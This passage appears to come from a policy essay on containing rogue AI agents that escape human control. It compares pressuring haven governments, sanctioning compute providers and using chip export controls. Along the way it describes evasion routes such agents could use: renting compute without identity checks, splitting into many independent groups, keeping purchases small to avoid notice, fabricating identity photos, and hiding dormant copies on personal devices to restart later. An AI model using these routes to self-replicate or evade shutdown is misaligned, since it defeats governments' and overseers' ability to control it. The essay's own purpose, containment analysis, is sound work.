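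In the discussion that followed, one researcher found this threat much less convincing than the threat of AI systems subverting important institutions from within. The researcher argued that rogue agents would operate at the edges of society and constantly have to avoid people trying to shut them down. They might earn money from crimes that are hard to stop, but it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. The more work they did, the more visible they would become. And if governments could agree to slow AI development as a whole, they could presumably also agree to cut off rogue agents.

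Others thought that access to legitimate compute would be hard to restrict. Many chips are untracked, including those in gaming computers, and some companies that rent out powerful chips ask customers for very little identification. One participant had rented three machines the week before, each with eight high-end chips, without any identity check. An agent could also recruit people to obtain hardware for it, and some countries might keep their rules loose to attract AI talent. If the agent operated as dozens or hundreds of separate groups, finding one would not expose the rest.

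The two sides were closer than this makes them sound. One researcher thought complete closure would be very hard but accepted that the world could keep rogue agents from getting most of the chip supply and limit how many agents there were. The researcher did not claim that such agents could take over or do great damage with those skills alone. The sceptic's case depends mainly on agents continuing to have too little compute to matter, which could be true even if governments never found them all.

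They also differed over how much hardware an agent would need. One rough estimate was that a very large model might need 64 to 96 chips, in eight to twelve machines of eight chips each, and that ordinary data-centre connections between the machines might just be fast enough. Barnett's estimate was only a few chips. A small provider could notice an agent renting 96 chips more easily than one renting four, which would look like any other customer. Models keep getting more efficient, so agents of a given ability will probably become harder to notice.

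Tests of the skills involved do only a little to settle this. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can obtain compute, copy themselves to other machines and get past a simple identity check with fabricated photographs. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified settings. Those results date from the third quarter of 2025, and models have become considerably more capable since.

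*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is more optimistic about know-your-customer rules, which it says would make access to powerful compute "traceable, auditable, and revocable". That may well be right for customers who train large models, the paper's concern, but it is less convincing for a rogue agent's small purchases. The evidence suggests that governments could cut off most paid access but not all.

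### The best case for pressing the haven

Unlike any provider, a haven government can search buildings, seize machines, cut off their electricity and give orders to state-owned companies. It can also act against copies whose suppliers don't know about them. If most of the agents are in one country, persuading its government could achieve more than listing providers, and much faster.

A haven government might also be easier to persuade than the Taliban were. Bin Laden was their guest and posed little danger to them, whereas an agent that nobody controls could attack the haven's own banks or power grid. A government that tolerates an agent for money, or because it doesn't care, can change its mind without betraying a religious commitment. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage the problem if only a few states refused to let others track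 their AI chips. The same could be true of states that shelter agents.

But this case holds only if there is one haven, or very few. Suppose that six governments each shelter 10 per cent of the agents and each has an independent 0.2 probability of complying. The expected cut is still 12 per cent, but the chance that all six comply is about one in 16,000. Agents could restart from any country that did not comply. Barnett also expects coordination on AI to become harder if countries become less closely aligned with the United States or China, since the two could no longer simply bring their allies along.

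Pressure is also no use if the government is willing but unable to act. A poor country may not know which machines in its territory an agent is using, and sanctions would leave it with even less money to find out. Other governments would do better to send investigators and equipment. It may be hard to tell whether a government can't act or won't, but offering help is an easy way to test this, because a government that really can't find the machines has good reason to accept.

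### The best case for listing providers

Listing suppliers doesn't require the consent of the haven government, which may be unable to give it. Other states can start before they know where the agent is or who is protecting it, and they can act against its suppliers in many countries at the same time. Most of those suppliers have no loyalty to the agent. They earn perhaps a few hundred dollars a month from it and could lose their bank accounts and carriers if they keep supplying it, so they should yield to much less pressure than a government would.

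Listing providers would be useful even if only some of them stopped supplying the agent. Each one that stops leaves the agent with fewer suppliers and probably higher prices, whereas a haven government that resists pressure for seven years may concede nothing until the end.

Listing can't make a deceived provider recognise its customer, though, so somebody has to find the agent and tell its suppliers, quickly and repeatedly. *Self-Sovereign Agent* doubts that rules aimed at places or particular companies would work well against agents that can cross borders and pay in cryptocurrency. It prefers changing the environment, for example by monitoring for unusual patterns in how software buys computing resources. Such monitoring would also make listing fairer, because governments would have something specific to warn a company about.

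If an agent is clearly in one country, depends on state-owned machines and has few copies elsewhere, pressing that country's government is more likely to work than listing providers. If the copies are spread over many countries and most of them pay private companies, listing those companies is more likely to work, provided somebody can identify them. Neither works well against an agent that runs mainly on hijacked machines in many countries.

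### Secondary sanctions and other combinations

Governments can also combine the two approaches, for instance through secondary sanctions. These threaten foreign companies that deal with a listed party, usually with losing access to American banks or being listed themselves, even if the companies have broken no American law.

Suppose the United States lists a host in the haven for knowingly serving a rogue agent. Under the listing alone, a network carrier in a third country could lawfully keep carrying the host's traffic, and a local bank could keep its account. Secondary sanctions would force both to choose between the host and their American business. Most would choose the American business, because it is usually worth far more.

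In the model, this would raise *r*, because more providers would refuse the agent, and lower *m*, because fewer others would take it on. If *r* rose from 0.7 to 0.85 and *m* fell from 0.83 to 0.6, the cut from listing would rise from 12 to 34 per cent. If governments also pressed the haven and the two effects were independent, the combined cut would be about 42 per cent. These numbers are again only illustrations. Even if a cut of that size were certain, it would delay growth by less than one doubling time, so governments would have to keep up the pressure.

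Governments could also use chip exports to press a haven. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and rely on a handful of suppliers for their equipment. Governments that control these exports could refuse new chips to any data centre that knowingly served a rogue agent, including one that belonged to the haven's government. The haven probably wants new chips more than it wants the agent. This pressure would work slowly, however, because chips already in the haven would keep running. Barnett also suggests building tamper-resistant location tracking into new chips, which would help investigators find out which country to press.

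Secondary sanctions have the least effect on companies that have already lost their Western business, such as a Russian host on several sanctions lists. They also cause resentment, because one country is telling another country's companies whom they may serve. A 1996 EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran. A European host could face a similar conflict between American and EU law if the US and the EU disagreed about which agents were rogue.

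Fear of losing a dollar account could also lead companies to drop whole groups of customers, as banks did with Somali remitters. Governments could reduce this risk by promising to penalise only companies that are still serving an agent a day after receiving a specific warning about it.

The order of the steps matters too. If governments press the haven first, its agents have time to move to providers elsewhere that are not yet looking for them. It would be better to warn the main providers and token issuers, privately and all at once, before making the demand on the haven. Fewer of its agents would then be able to move, so the haven's compliance would be more effective. The haven's own companies might also press their government once they saw foreign customers and suppliers leaving.

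Ending the sanctions could be the hardest part. A haven has a reason to comply only if it believes that complying will end the sanctions. But Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before the threat is gone would essentially restore the original problem, because an agent could leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices and restart them once the restrictions eased. Since nobody can verify that every copy is gone, governments could instead promise to end the sanctions in return for things they can check, such as access for inspectors and the prompt shutdown of any machine they identify. They could then lift the sanctions on the haven but keep the checks on providers.
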